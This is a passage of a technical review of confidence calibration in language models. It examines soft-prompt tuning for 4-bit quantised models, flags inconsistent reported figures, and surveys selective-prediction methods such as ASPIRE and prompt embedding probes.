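UBCE is lowest for the model that is fully confident in every answer, while the Brier score and log loss are lowest at a confidence of 0.7. A drop in UBCE can therefore mean that a model has become more overconfident. For a perfectly calibrated model, UBCE is exactly twice the Brier score and is zero only if the model is always fully confident and always right.

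Zhong and colleagues seem to have had that ideal in mind. They describe a perfectly calibrated model as one whose confidence approaches 1 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones. Such confidence would always separate right answers from wrong ones, which is a much stronger property than calibration.

Tan and colleagues raise the same objection to a reinforcement-learning reward built from the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Smoothing probably makes the problem milder. If the target is the share of right answers over many attempts at one question, it is close to q rather than 0 or 1, so the absolute difference is smallest near p = q. UBCE doesn't reduce the problem in this way, because it compares each confidence with a single right-or-wrong label.

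The second theorem also doesn't support Zhong and colleagues' argument that minimising an upper bound on UBCE naturally reduces the calibration error, because UBCE can rise even as the bound falls. In the table, moving every confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts log loss from 0.76 to 0.61 but raises UBCE from 0.34 to 0.42. Log loss on confidence is a good training target because it is proper, and UBCE is not needed to justify it.

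### What did the loss actually cover?

It isn't clear that Zhong and colleagues trained on that loss. The formula in their main text is the ordinary next-token loss on a text t₁, …, tₙ:

L = Σᵢ −ln P(tᵢ₊₁ | question, soft tokens, t₁, …, tᵢ).

In the main text, their second theorem bounds UBCE by such a sum over the tokens of the correct answer, but the proof in the appendix bounds it by log loss on the confidence instead. The main-text version is false in general. A model could give the correct answer's text a probability of 0.99, a loss of 0.01, and still split evenly between "yes" and "no" when asked whether that answer is correct, which would make UBCE 0.5.

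If the text is the correct answer, the soft tokens learn to answer the questions. Confidence would improve only indirectly, for example because an overconfident model now gets more questions right. The pseudocode fits this reading because it compares the model's output with a target, and the accompanying text describes the aim as steering the frozen model toward the correct output. Nakkiran and colleagues give some reason to expect next-token training on answers to calibrate the probabilities of those answers. They give no comparable reason for a later "yes" or "no", and they exclude stated confidence from their scope.

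If the text is instead a correctness label after one of the model's own answers, the soft tokens are trained directly on confidence. With "yes" and "no" as labels, this would be the proper log loss described above. Two details support this reading: a figure caption places the loss "on the confidence prediction", and the description of the training data says each example includes the model's response and a correctness score used as the label.

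The loss might also cover the whole sequence of question, answer and label. The label would then be one of dozens of terms in the loss, and most of the gradient would come from predicting the wording of questions and answers.

The reported losses weakly suggest that the training loss was averaged over all the tokens of a text, rather than computed only on the confidences. For the two 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B, the final validation losses were 0.21 and 0.25, while the tuned model's UBCE on ARC-Challenge was between 0.38 and 0.46. Log loss on the same confidences could not be lower than UBCE, but an average over all the tokens easily could, because many of them are easy to predict. The evidence is weak because the validation examples may differ from the test answers, some of which came from other models. The training code, which the paper links to on GitHub, should settle the question, since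 it has to specify which positions count toward the loss.

### When a proper loss produces calibration

Minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Its expected value is lowest when the model's confidences equal the true chances, but the soft tokens can produce only some sets of confidences, and the true chances are unlikely to be among them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. A single input x comes from the range −3 to 1 when the label is 0 and from −1 to 3 when the label is 1, with both labels equally common. Between −1 and 1, the true chance of a 1 is one half. Logistic regression has to fit an S-shaped curve, so its predictions in that range climb from below one half to above it, and they are miscalibrated. A flat curve at 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated here, but its log loss is higher.

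They also identify the condition that does guarantee calibration. For any strictly proper loss (one whose expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true probability), a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its confidences would lower the expected loss. For example, if answers given with confidence 0.9 are right 70% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss, but if they are right 90% of the time, no replacement does. A model can meet this condition while its loss is far above the lowest possible value.

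For models that are only roughly calibrated, Błasiok and colleagues consider adjustments κ(p) = p + η(p), where the change η varies no faster than p itself. The post-processing gap is the largest drop in Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE without bins, and prove that

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

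In the example of sixty answers at 0.9 and forty at 0.6, the best adjustment lowers 0.9 to 0.7 and leaves 0.6 unchanged. The Brier score falls from 0.246 to 0.222, so the gap is 0.024. The smooth calibration error is 0.12, so the inequality becomes 0.0144 ≤ 0.024 ≤ 0.24. A similar result holds for log loss, with adjustments to the logit.

The gap has to be small on new answers as well as on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that older image classifiers were badly calibrated despite a proper loss because developers trained them until they fitted small datasets almost perfectly, without making the gap small on new images. Zhong and colleagues made 50 passes over at most 8,000 examples while adjusting about a million numbers, so their training loss is a weak guide to the gap on new questions.

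### Can soft tokens make these adjustments?

In the simplest case, soft tokens can reproduce Platt scaling. In the toy attention head from the previous section, soft tokens with an average value u and a share λ of the attention turn the logit z into (1 − λ)z + λu. If λ and u are the same for every question, this is Platt scaling with a = 1 − λ and b = λu. The example above needs a ≈ 0.25 and b ≈ 0.31, which corresponds to λ = 0.75 and u ≈ 0.41. Because a can't exceed 1, the toy head can only shrink differences between logits, which suits an overconfident model but not an underconfident one. In a full transformer, later layers can amplify the soft tokens' effect, so this limit may not apply.

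However, there is no general guarantee of calibration. Błasiok and colleagues obtain one when adjusting an allowed model always gives another allowed model and adds little complexity. Deep networks roughly satisfy this, because a few extra layers can compute the adjustment. A soft prompt adds no layers, so the frozen weights alone determine whether some other set of 256 vectors would turn every 0.9 into 0.7 and leave every 0.6 unchanged.

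The best objective may depend largely on which adjustments the model can learn easily. Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation of why base models are calibrated by training small LoRA updates on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With these updates, each model had to predict the distribution of its own final answers to school mathematics problems before it wrote anything. Where the updates learned this well, the underlying model also tended to be well calibrated. Repeating the experiment with soft tokens instead of LoRA would show how much a frozen model can learn this way.

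Adjusting the probability of a "yes" or "no" after a finished answer should be easier than adjusting the probability of the answer itself. To lower its confidence in "Paris", a model has to shift probability away from every phrasing of that answer, token by token, and needs a running estimate of which answer its sentence will give. After the answer, it only has to change one logit difference at one position. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B already stores a confidence estimate at that point, which suggests that the necessary information is often available there.

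A developer can check the tuned model by fitting temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression to its confidences on one set of marked answers, then measuring the Brier score on another. If the score drops clearly, the soft-token training missed a simple correction, and the developer can keep applying the fitted map to the tuned model's confidences. If none of these maps helps, the remaining calibration error is probably small, though a map that rises in some places and falls in others could still lower the score.

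## What did the 2025 experiment on quantised models find?

Zhong and colleagues set out to show that 4-bit quantisation makes a model's confidence less reliable and that a soft prompt can correct this. By their measures, quantisation raised the error in 41 of 48 comparisons and tuning lowered it in 38 of 48. But tuning greatly improved one of their three models even though quantisation had hardly changed it, and another model still had a worse Brier score after tuning than its full-precision original in every case. The soft prompts often made the models' confidence more reliable, but the experiment gives little reason to think they did so by undoing the effects of quantisation.

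### How the experiment worked

Quantisation replaces each weight with a nearby value from a short list. In the simplest 4-bit method, round-to-nearest, each small group of weights shares a scale, and each weight becomes that scale multiplied by a whole number from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the scale is 0.10, so 0.26 becomes 0.30 and 0.04 becomes 0. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated this method on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, where it turned about 16% of the weights into zeros.

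Zhong and colleagues used more refined methods, BNB and GPTQ. BNB, short for the bitsandbytes library, also rounds weights individually but spaces its 16 values to suit the usual spread of weights. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and picks rounded weights that keep each layer's output close to the original. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 7B, each in full precision and in both 4-bit forms. They took the idea of adding soft tokens to a compressed model from an earlier paper, *Compress, Then Prompt*, which aimed to restore accuracy.

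The questions came from two multiple-choice sets, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, but the models had to write out an answer from the options instead of picking a letter. Each model answered every question seven times, always choosing the most likely next token, with its earlier answers added to the prompt. This produced between one and seven different answers per model for each question. Every model then rated all the answers, including those from the other models. Zhong and colleagues measured each model's confidence in two ways. CCTP was the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct, and VCAA was a number the model stated after seeing alternative answers.

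All the models rate the same answers, so differences in their scores can only come from their confidence, not their accuracy. However, the pool is unlike normal use, where a model rates its own first answer. The pool's difficulty also depends on how many of its answers are right, a number Zhong and colleagues do not report.

Zhong and colleagues initialised the 256 soft tokens from their written instruction, then trained them on questions, answers and correctness scores from the same two datasets. They do not describe separating training questions from test questions, so the soft prompts may have been tested on questions used to train them.

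### The effect of quantisation

The 48 comparisons cover three models, two datasets, two 4-bit methods, two ways of reading a model's confidence and two measures of error, the Brier score and UBCE. Both measures are calculated from the same confidence values, so the comparisons are not all independent. Quantisation raised the error in 21 of the 24 comparisons that used the Brier score.

In 21 of the 48 comparisons, the error changed by less than 2% of its original value, and for Mistral it never changed by more than 3%. The experiment had no repeated runs or margins of error, so differences this small could be noise. The clear damage came from GPTQ, which raised Llama's Brier score for stated confidence on ARC-Challenge by 48% and Qwen's Brier score for the "yes" reading by 24% on one dataset and 36% on the other.

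If the model list given by Zhong and colleagues is accurate, eight of the 48 comparisons set a quantised base version of Qwen2.5-7B against the full-precision instruct version. They list the full-precision model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the GPTQ model as a version of the same, but the BNB model as "Qwen2.5-7B-bnb-4bit", without "Instruct". Qwen, the developer, uses the name without "Instruct" for the base model. Unsloth's *Qwen 2.5* collection, which includes the listed BNB model, has a separate entry for the Instruct version, and PromptLayer's *Qwen2.5-7B-bnb-4bit* page describes the listed file as a quantised base model. Any difference in those eight comparisons would combine the effects of quantisation and post-training, and post-training often changes calibration more. Error was higher after quantisation in all eight, and in 33 of the other 40.

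### Did tuning undo the damage?

Tuning lowered the Brier score and UBCE in 19 of 24 cases each. All 16 of Mistral's scores improved. Qwen's stated confidence also improved by every measure, but its UBCE on the "yes" reading rose by 40% to 53%. Overconfident models get better UBCE scores, so UBCE can rise even when calibration improves. The Brier scores for the same readings fell by 10% and 15% in the GPTQ model and rose by 3% and 5% in the BNB model.

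Multiplying the two changes shows whether tuning brought a model back to its original level. On ARC-Challenge with the "yes" reading, BNB quantisation raised Mistral's Brier score by 1.7% and tuning then cut it by 43%. Since 1.017 × 0.570 = 0.58, the tuned model's score was 42% below that of the full-precision model. For Llama in the same condition, a 21% rise and an 11% cut left the score 7% above full precision. The table gives the Brier scores for all 24 cases, with each row covering four cases from two datasets and two 4-bit methods.

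| Model and reading | Change from quantisation | Change from tuning | Tuned model against full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "yes" | +8% to +24% | −16% to +16% | +3% to +25% |
| Llama, stated | +2% to +48% | −32% to +16% | +2% to +18% |
| Mistral, "yes" | −3% to +3% | −43% to −35% | −42% to −37% |
| Mistral, stated | −1% to +2% | −44% to −26% | −43% to −26% |
| Qwen, "yes" | +2% to +36% | −15% to +5% | +7% to +16% |
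| Qwen, stated | +1% to +7% | −53% to −40% | −53% to −36% |

In 12 cases the tuned model did at least 26% better than the full-precision original, and in the other 12 it did worse. The large gains all came where quantisation had done little harm, and the models it had harmed most did not fully recover. This suggests that the soft prompts mostly corrected errors the models had before quantisation, such as the overconfidence that post-training produces.

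Training a soft prompt on the full-precision models would test this directly. If that prompt also cut Mistral's Brier score by about 40%, the gain would not depend on quantisation. Zhong and colleagues don't report this test, or what happens when the models receive the starting instruction as ordinary text, without any training. The instruction is to treat incorrect or long-winded responses as inadequate, which might by itself change how readily a model answers "yes".

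The paper illustrates the effect of tuning with average confidences on ARC-Challenge. On the "yes" reading, average confidence in right answers rose from 0.61 to 0.81 in a GPTQ model and from 0.63 to 0.76 in a BNB model. Average stated confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.85 to 0.74 in the GPTQ model and from 0.86 to 0.21 in the BNB model. But these figures use the "yes" reading only for right answers and stated confidence only for wrong ones. A soft prompt could therefore produce the first result by making the model say "yes" more often to everything, and the second by lowering every stated percentage.

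### The comparison with simpler methods

Zhong and colleagues compared their soft prompt with temperature scaling and isotonic regression on one model, Mistral, and one dataset, ARC-Challenge. These are the Brier scores, with the score for a constant confidence of 0.5 for reference.

| Method | "Yes", GPTQ | "Yes", BNB | Stated, GPTQ | Stated, BNB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
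| Isotonic regression | 0.261 | 0.298 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Soft prompt | 0.181 | 0.176 | 0.244 | 0.286 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

They write that the soft prompt beat both baselines on every metric, but in the last column it lost to both and to the constant. For stated confidence in the GPTQ model, the soft prompt led isotonic regression by only 0.004. It won clearly on the "yes" reading and had the lowest UBCE in all four conditions, though UBCE is a poor way to rank calibration methods.

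The temperature-scaling baseline was barely useful. Its UBCE was 0.499 in all four conditions, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores exactly 0.5. The fitted temperature must have been so high that it pushed nearly every confidence to 0.5. That happens when a model's confident answers are right only about half the time or less. Temperature scaling can't do better in that case, because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Platt scaling can, since it also fits an offset, but Zhong and colleagues did not test it.

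The isotonic result of 0.298 is harder to explain. Isotonic regression can predict the overall accuracy a for every answer, which gives a Brier score of a(1 − a), so it can't score above 0.25 on the answers used to fit it. A score of 0.298 on other answers means that the fitting sample had a different mix of answers or was too small. Zhong and colleagues do not say which answers they used to fit either baseline.

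The soft prompt's score of 0.176 is also hard to judge without knowing how many answers were right. Zhong and colleagues, discussing why the tuned models rarely reported low confidence, say that the data contained the model's own responses and consisted mostly of correct answers. If 77% of the answers were right, always reporting a confidence of 0.77 would score 0.177, almost the same. If the tuned model's new answers were added to the pool, part of the improvement could also come from an easier set of answers.

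### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the reported scores can't both be correct for the same set of answers. UBCE is the mean of |p − y|, and the Brier score is the mean of its square. The mean of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so

Brier score ≥ UBCE².

On the "yes" reading, the tuned BNB version of Mistral has a UBCE of 0.455 on ARC-Challenge, which requires a Brier score of at least 0.207, but the reported score is 0.176. The GPTQ version has a UBCE of 0.456, which requires a Brier score of at least 0.208, but the reported score is 0.181. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral with 256 soft tokens has a UBCE of 0.505, which requires a Brier score of at least 0.255, but the reported score is 0.240.

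Rounding is far too small to explain this. The two measures may have been calculated from different sets of answers, or UBCE may have weighted right and wrong answers differently from the Brier score. In either case, the falls of 35% to 43% in Mistral's Brier score on the "yes" reading, which are among the largest improvements in the study, need checking against the raw confidences. The scores for stated confidence satisfy the inequality.

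A second discrepancy concerns how much quantisation harmed Qwen. In the main results, quantisation hardly changed the UBCE of the 7B model's stated confidence on ARC-Challenge (+0.2% with BNB and −1.6% with GPTQ). In a separate comparison of model sizes, the same measure on the same dataset rose by 26% with BNB and 24% with GPTQ. The quantised models' UBCE is consistent between the two experiments, so the difference seems to come from the full-precision model, whose UBCE is 0.357 in the second and must have been about 0.448 in the first.

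### Larger models and longer prompts

The size comparison covers Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It reports only the UBCE of their stated confidence on ARC-Challenge.

| Version | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.394 | 0.357 | 0.436 | 0.187 |
| GPTQ | 0.482 | 0.473 | 0.408 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.184 |
| GPTQ, tuned | 0.253 | 0.454 | 0.321 | 0.216 | 0.471 | 0.145 |
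| BNB | 0.603 | 0.482 | 0.358 | 0.449 | 0.457 | 0.189 |
| BNB, tuned | 0.259 | 0.469 | 0.319 | 0.270 | 0.415 | 0.165 |

The quantised model had a lower UBCE than the original in four of the 12 comparisons, including both versions of the smallest model, although Zhong and colleagues conclude that quantisation harms calibration at every size. The differences were about 1% at 32 billion parameters. Tuning lowered UBCE in all but one of the 12 cases, the 14B model with GPTQ. The reductions ranged from 3% to 57%, with no clear trend by size. Without Brier scores, it's impossible to know how much of this was better calibration and how much was more extreme confidence.

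Longer prompts gave mixed results. For Mistral's stated confidence on CommonsenseQA, UBCE fell from 0.431 with 128 soft tokens to 0.380 with 256 and 0.351 with 512, and the Brier score also improved. On the "yes" reading, increasing the prompt from 256 to 512 tokens lowered UBCE from 0.505 to 0.447 but worsened the Brier score.

### What happened to accuracy

Zhong and colleagues measured Mistral's accuracy on the two datasets that supplied the training examples, before and after tuning. Accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points on average, but more than half of that came from the BNB model's 16-point gain on CommonsenseQA. The GPTQ model rose from 64.8% to 74.6% on ARC-Challenge and fell from 45.5% to 44.8% on CommonsenseQA. Some of the gains may come from better use of the answer format, and some from memorisation of questions that also appeared in training.

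MMLU was not among the training data, so it gives a cleaner test of the side effects. The BNB version of Llama lost 1.9 points overall and did worse in 15 of 17 subject groups. The largest loss was in computer science, from 63.8% to 59.0%. Zhong and colleagues describe this as preserving the model's general ability, and a loss of two points may be acceptable in many uses. But they measured accuracy on MMLU and not confidence, so the study does not test whether the improved calibration carries over to a dataset the soft prompt was not trained on.

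### Does quantisation harm calibration in other studies?

Other work supports a weaker version of the claim. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026), Yang, Hou and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models on nine datasets, including the three models and two datasets that Zhong and colleagues used. They read confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. BNB quantisation raised the Brier score in 82% of the 72 model-dataset combinations and lowered accuracy in 85%, but raised ECE in only 67%. With GPTQ, ECE rose in 58% to 65% of combinations when the sample text was generic or consisted of random questions.

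The Brier score rises more often than ECE partly because it also reflects accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence drops from 72% to 69% accuracy, and its confidence drops to match, ECE stays at zero but the Brier score rises from 0.20 to 0.21. Calibration worsens only when confidence doesn't fall along with accuracy. On six of Yang and colleagues' datasets, BNB lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points but average confidence by less than one point, so ECE rose by 0.015. GPTQ with random questions as its sample text lowered both by about 3.5 points, so ECE rose by only 0.002. Both methods slightly narrowed the gap between confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, from about 0.135 to 0.125.

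Quantisation can harm small models much more. Khan and colleagues found that simulated 4-bit rounding cut the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 49% to 35% on four multiple-choice benchmarks, while its average confidence stayed at 0.68. Its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.33, and its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.56, barely better than chance. The larger Qwen3-1.7B was less affected, with ECE rising from 0.24 to 0.28 and AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.75. At 6 and 8 bits, neither model's calibration changed much. Adding random noise of the same size as the 4-bit rounding errors also raised ECE in both models, so the harm doesn't seem to be specific to rounding. These results come from the crudest 4-bit method, and commonly used methods do less damage.

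Quantisation affects some answers much more than others. In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) tested GPTQ on an earlier generation of models and found that it changed confidence most where the original model had been unsure. The logistic function explains part of this, because adding 0.4 to a logit moves a confidence of 0.50 to 0.60 but one of 0.95 only to 0.97. Nearly tied answers can also change places. Yang and colleagues prove that the preferred option stays the same if quantisation changes every option's score by less than half the gap between the top two. Calibration error usually rose in Proskurina and colleagues' experiments, though it fell in a number of cases. For LLaMA 7B on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, it rose by about a tenth of its original value.

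Whether quantisation improves or worsens calibration can depend on how researchers calculate confidence. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) had three versions of Mistral 7B sort sentences from medical abstracts into five categories. They scored each category by either the sum or the mean of its tokens' log probabilities. With one of their two main prompts, 4-bit quantisation of the biomedical version, BioMistral, lowered ECE from 0.104 to 0.063 using the sum but raised it from 0.296 to 0.329 using the mean. The choice between sum and mean affected ECE far more than quantisation did. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) likewise reports only small changes in average confidence, usually slight falls at 4 bits.

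### Cheaper ways to repair a quantised model

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a single fitted temperature offset the rise in ECE. On the six multiple-choice datasets, the average ECE of BNB models went from 0.015 above that of the uncorrected full-precision models to 0.050 below it. For GPTQ models with WikiText as the sample text, it went from 0.015 above to 0.048 below. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Yang and colleagues looked for the best temperature in each setting and did not correct the full-precision models in the same way. Still, a 4-bit model with a tuned temperature can have a lower ECE than the uncorrected original without any soft prompt, so a lower ECE than the original isn't evidence that a method has repaired damage from quantisation. Temperature scaling also can't restore an answer that quantisation has changed.

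Khan and colleagues also tested a method that needs no labelled answers. They asked each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and averaged the probabilities. This cut the ECE of the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B from 0.33 to 0.09 and raised its accuracy from 35% to 48%, but it requires four runs of the model instead of one. Averaging works because a badly quantised small model tends to favour one position in the list, regardless of which answer is there.

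Developers can also limit the damage in advance by choosing better sample text for GPTQ. Yang and colleagues mixed ordinary text with questions on which the full-precision model gave two options similar probabilities. In a test of whether a passage contains the answer to a question, models quantised with this mixture gave the same answer as the originals 85% of the time, compared with 74% when the sample was WikiText alone. A different mixture worked better on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

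Any correction is safer to fit after quantisation. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered only when their confidence passed a threshold. Thresholds fitted separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits kept the error rate below the 10% target at every precision. The soft prompt in the 2025 experiment was likewise trained on the quantised model.

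Yang and colleagues cite the soft-prompt method, as do Rasmussen and Qin, but neither group ran it, and there seems to be no independent replication. A useful replication would train the same soft prompt on the full-precision and 4-bit versions of each model, keep the test questions and the pool of answers fixed, and compare the results with temperature and Platt scaling fitted to the same training data.

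## Can soft tokens teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Soft tokens can improve how well a model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, at least on questions similar to those used in training. Calibration alone doesn't provide this separation, and temperature scaling can't improve the separation. Chen and colleagues trained soft tokens for this purpose in 2023 with a method called ASPIRE, and a 2026 method does something similar with newer models.

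### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a model gives each of its answers a score and withholds those that score below a threshold. It can instead reply "I don't know" or pass the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, raises accuracy on the remaining answers.

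Suppose a model's five answers, ranked from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accuracy is 100% at 20% and 40% coverage, 67% at 60%, 75% at 80%, and 60% at full coverage. The area under the accuracy–coverage curve (AUACC) is the average accuracy over all coverage levels, here about 80%. AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, because the right answer has the higher score in five of the six right–wrong pairs.

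Unlike AUROC, AUACC also depends on how many answers are right. A random order gives an AUACC of about a, where a is the overall accuracy, and a perfect order gives a(1 − ln a). For a model that is right 80% of the time, these values are about 80% and 98%.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when to reject a case if errors and rejections have known penalties. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a rejection, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.8. Applying that rule directly requires calibrated confidence, but a developer who wants to send the least reliable fifth of the answers to a reviewer only needs confidence scores that rank the answers correctly by how likely they are to be right.

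### How ASPIRE works

ASPIRE keeps the model frozen and trains two soft prompts of 50 tokens each.

1. The first soft prompt goes before the question. Chen and colleagues train it with the ordinary next-token loss on reference answers, so that the model gets better at the task.
2. With this prompt in place, the model generates ten answers to each training question by beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most likely ones.
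3. A program labels an answer right if its wording almost matches the reference answer, and wrong otherwise. The training set keeps the reference answer, up to two other right answers and up to ten wrong ones.
4. The second soft prompt goes after the answer. Training adjusts it to predict the word "correct" or "wrong", using log loss, while the first prompt stays fixed.
5. The final score combines this prediction with the likelihood of the answer, adjusted for length:

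score = 0.75 · ln(likelihood) + 0.25 · ln P("correct").

An answer with a likelihood of 0.8 but a P("correct") of 0.3 scores −0.47. One with a likelihood of 0.7 and a P("correct") of 0.9 scores −0.29, so it ranks higher despite being less likely.

The wrong answers used in training have to be varied and plausible. When Chen and colleagues replaced beam search with sampling, the model repeated the same answers at a very low temperature and produced random ones at a very high temperature. Either setting lowered AUROC on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, from 80.25% to about 78%.

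The loss gives right and wrong answers equal total weight, however often the model is right, so P("correct") is not a calibrated probability, even in theory. If the model is right 80% of the time and the training answers are otherwise typical of its output, an answer with P("correct") = 0.5 would be right about 80% of the time. Adding ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the logit would correct this without changing how the answers rank.

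### What the second soft prompt added

The main results are for OPT-2.7B, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2022. The table gives AUROC in percent. Every row uses the first soft prompt, so the answers are the same and only the scores differ. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions without a passage, and SQuAD asks about Wikipedia passages.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
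| Answer likelihood | 74.23 | 81.74 | 75.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 74.61 | 81.55 | 76.53 |
| Untrained self-evaluation | 50.76 | 56.03 | 56.99 |
| Second soft prompt alone | 76.08 | 76.39 | 79.48 |
| ASPIRE's combined score | 80.25 | 84.44 | 82.60 |

Semantic entropy, the best baseline on CoQA, samples ten answers per question and measures how much they differ in meaning. ASPIRE needs only one extra pass through the model, and its AUACC on CoQA was 92.63%, compared with 91.23% for semantic entropy. Since 80.45% of the answers were right, semantic entropy's score is 62% of the way from a random ranking of the answers to a perfect one, and ASPIRE's is 70%.

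The combined score beat both of its parts on all three datasets. On TriviaQA, the second soft prompt alone did worse than likelihood, probably because there was no passage to check the answer against and the frozen model often lacked the relevant knowledge.

The first soft prompt also improved ranking. On SQuAD it raised accuracy from 36% to 83% and the AUROC of answer likelihood from 57.20% to 75.72%, a larger gain than the second prompt added. But it did not improve untrained self-evaluation, whose AUROC on CoQA was 52.26% before and 50.76% after. Training soft tokens only on correct answers may therefore do little to help a model judge whether its own answers are correct. This limitation may apply to the 2025 experiment on quantised models, where it is unclear whether the loss covered the answers or the correctness labels.

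ASPIRE needs a lot of labelled data. On CoQA, its AUROC was 67.01% with 1,000 training examples, 73.72% with 2,000, 78.29% with 10,000 and 80.25% with 50,000. With 1,000 examples, it did worse than semantic entropy on the model without a soft prompt (70.96%). Chen and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed, so training went through the smallest set hundreds of times, and overfitting may explain part of the gap.

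Chen and colleagues did not measure ECE, so their results show better ranking but not better calibration. Their trained models were also small and are now old. Untrained self-evaluation was near chance on CoQA even for OPT-30B, at 51.10%, but newer models do better. Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The average log probability of the answer's tokens ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) argues that an extra self-checking pass is worthwhile only if it improves on such scores, which take almost no extra computation.

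### A test on newer models

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) combined soft tokens with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's internal vectors. They trained both together, using log loss on right-or-wrong labels, and kept the model frozen. About five soft tokens often worked best. For Qwen3 8B, five soft tokens and the probe have only 24,577 trained parameters in total.

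The natural baseline is a linear probe without soft tokens. Each pair in the table lists the baseline's AUROC first and the AUROC with soft tokens second. GSM8K contains school math problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.766, 0.793 | 0.821, 0.879 | 0.514, 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.762, 0.856 | 0.776, 0.839 | 0.700, 0.734 |
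| Qwen3 32B | 0.755, 0.868 | 0.704, 0.783 | 0.737, 0.838 |

The gain was larger than sampling error could explain in eight of the nine cases. This is better evidence for soft tokens than ASPIRE's comparison with untrained prompts, because the baseline here also learned from labelled answers. It also shows that the benefit isn't limited to small, old models.

Soft tokens at the start of the input worked best in six of the nine cases, and soft tokens at the end in only one, perhaps because those at the start can also change how the model processes the question and answer.

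Some of this skill probably comes from the model's knowledge of the subject rather than from any trace of its uncertainty while answering. Mrykhin and Malykh also had models judge one another's TriviaQA answers. The largest, Qwen3 32B, was usually the best judge, even of answers another model had written.

The learned ranking transferred poorly to other kinds of questions. For Gemma 3 12B, the method trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third had an AUROC of 0.63 on TriviaQA, 0.53 on MedQA and 0.52 on GSM8K. On GSM8K, the probe without soft tokens did better, at 0.57.

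### Changing how often a model abstains

Soft tokens can also train a model to abstain without a separate score. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) used a loss that favours "I don't know" early in training and gives more weight to right answers later. The loss also penalises known wrong answers and large departures from the original model's output.

The soft prompt had small effects. On WebQuestions, a set of questions from real search queries, it reduced Gemma 3 12B's wrong answers from 40.0% to 37.3% and raised its right answers from 55% to 56%. On the much harder SimpleQA, the tuned model still answered 86% of the questions wrongly and abstained on only 3%. On one dataset, HaluEval, tuning reduced Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions from 6.3% to 1.3% and raised its wrong answers by one percentage point.

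In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained the input vector of a single new token on written definitions of hallucination, the production of false but plausible statements. Prompts that negated the token reduced false answers mainly by making the model abstain more often, which doesn't necessarily mean it became better at judging when to abstain.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained by pushing its internal vectors toward high or low confidence. The strongest changes moved the share of multiple-choice questions it answered from 33.5% to 93%, but accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. Withholding two thirds of the answers would have raised accuracy much more if the model had been good at picking out the wrong ones.

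### A trained confidence token

In *GrACE*, Zhang, Liu and Patras (2025) added a confidence token to the model's vocabulary. The model learns to produce this token at the end of each response, and the token's probability is the model's confidence in that response. To set training targets, they scored answers with a linear probe, grouped those with similar scores, and used each group's accuracy as the target for its members. The loss is the squared difference between confidence and target, plus a term that helps preserve the model's original answers.

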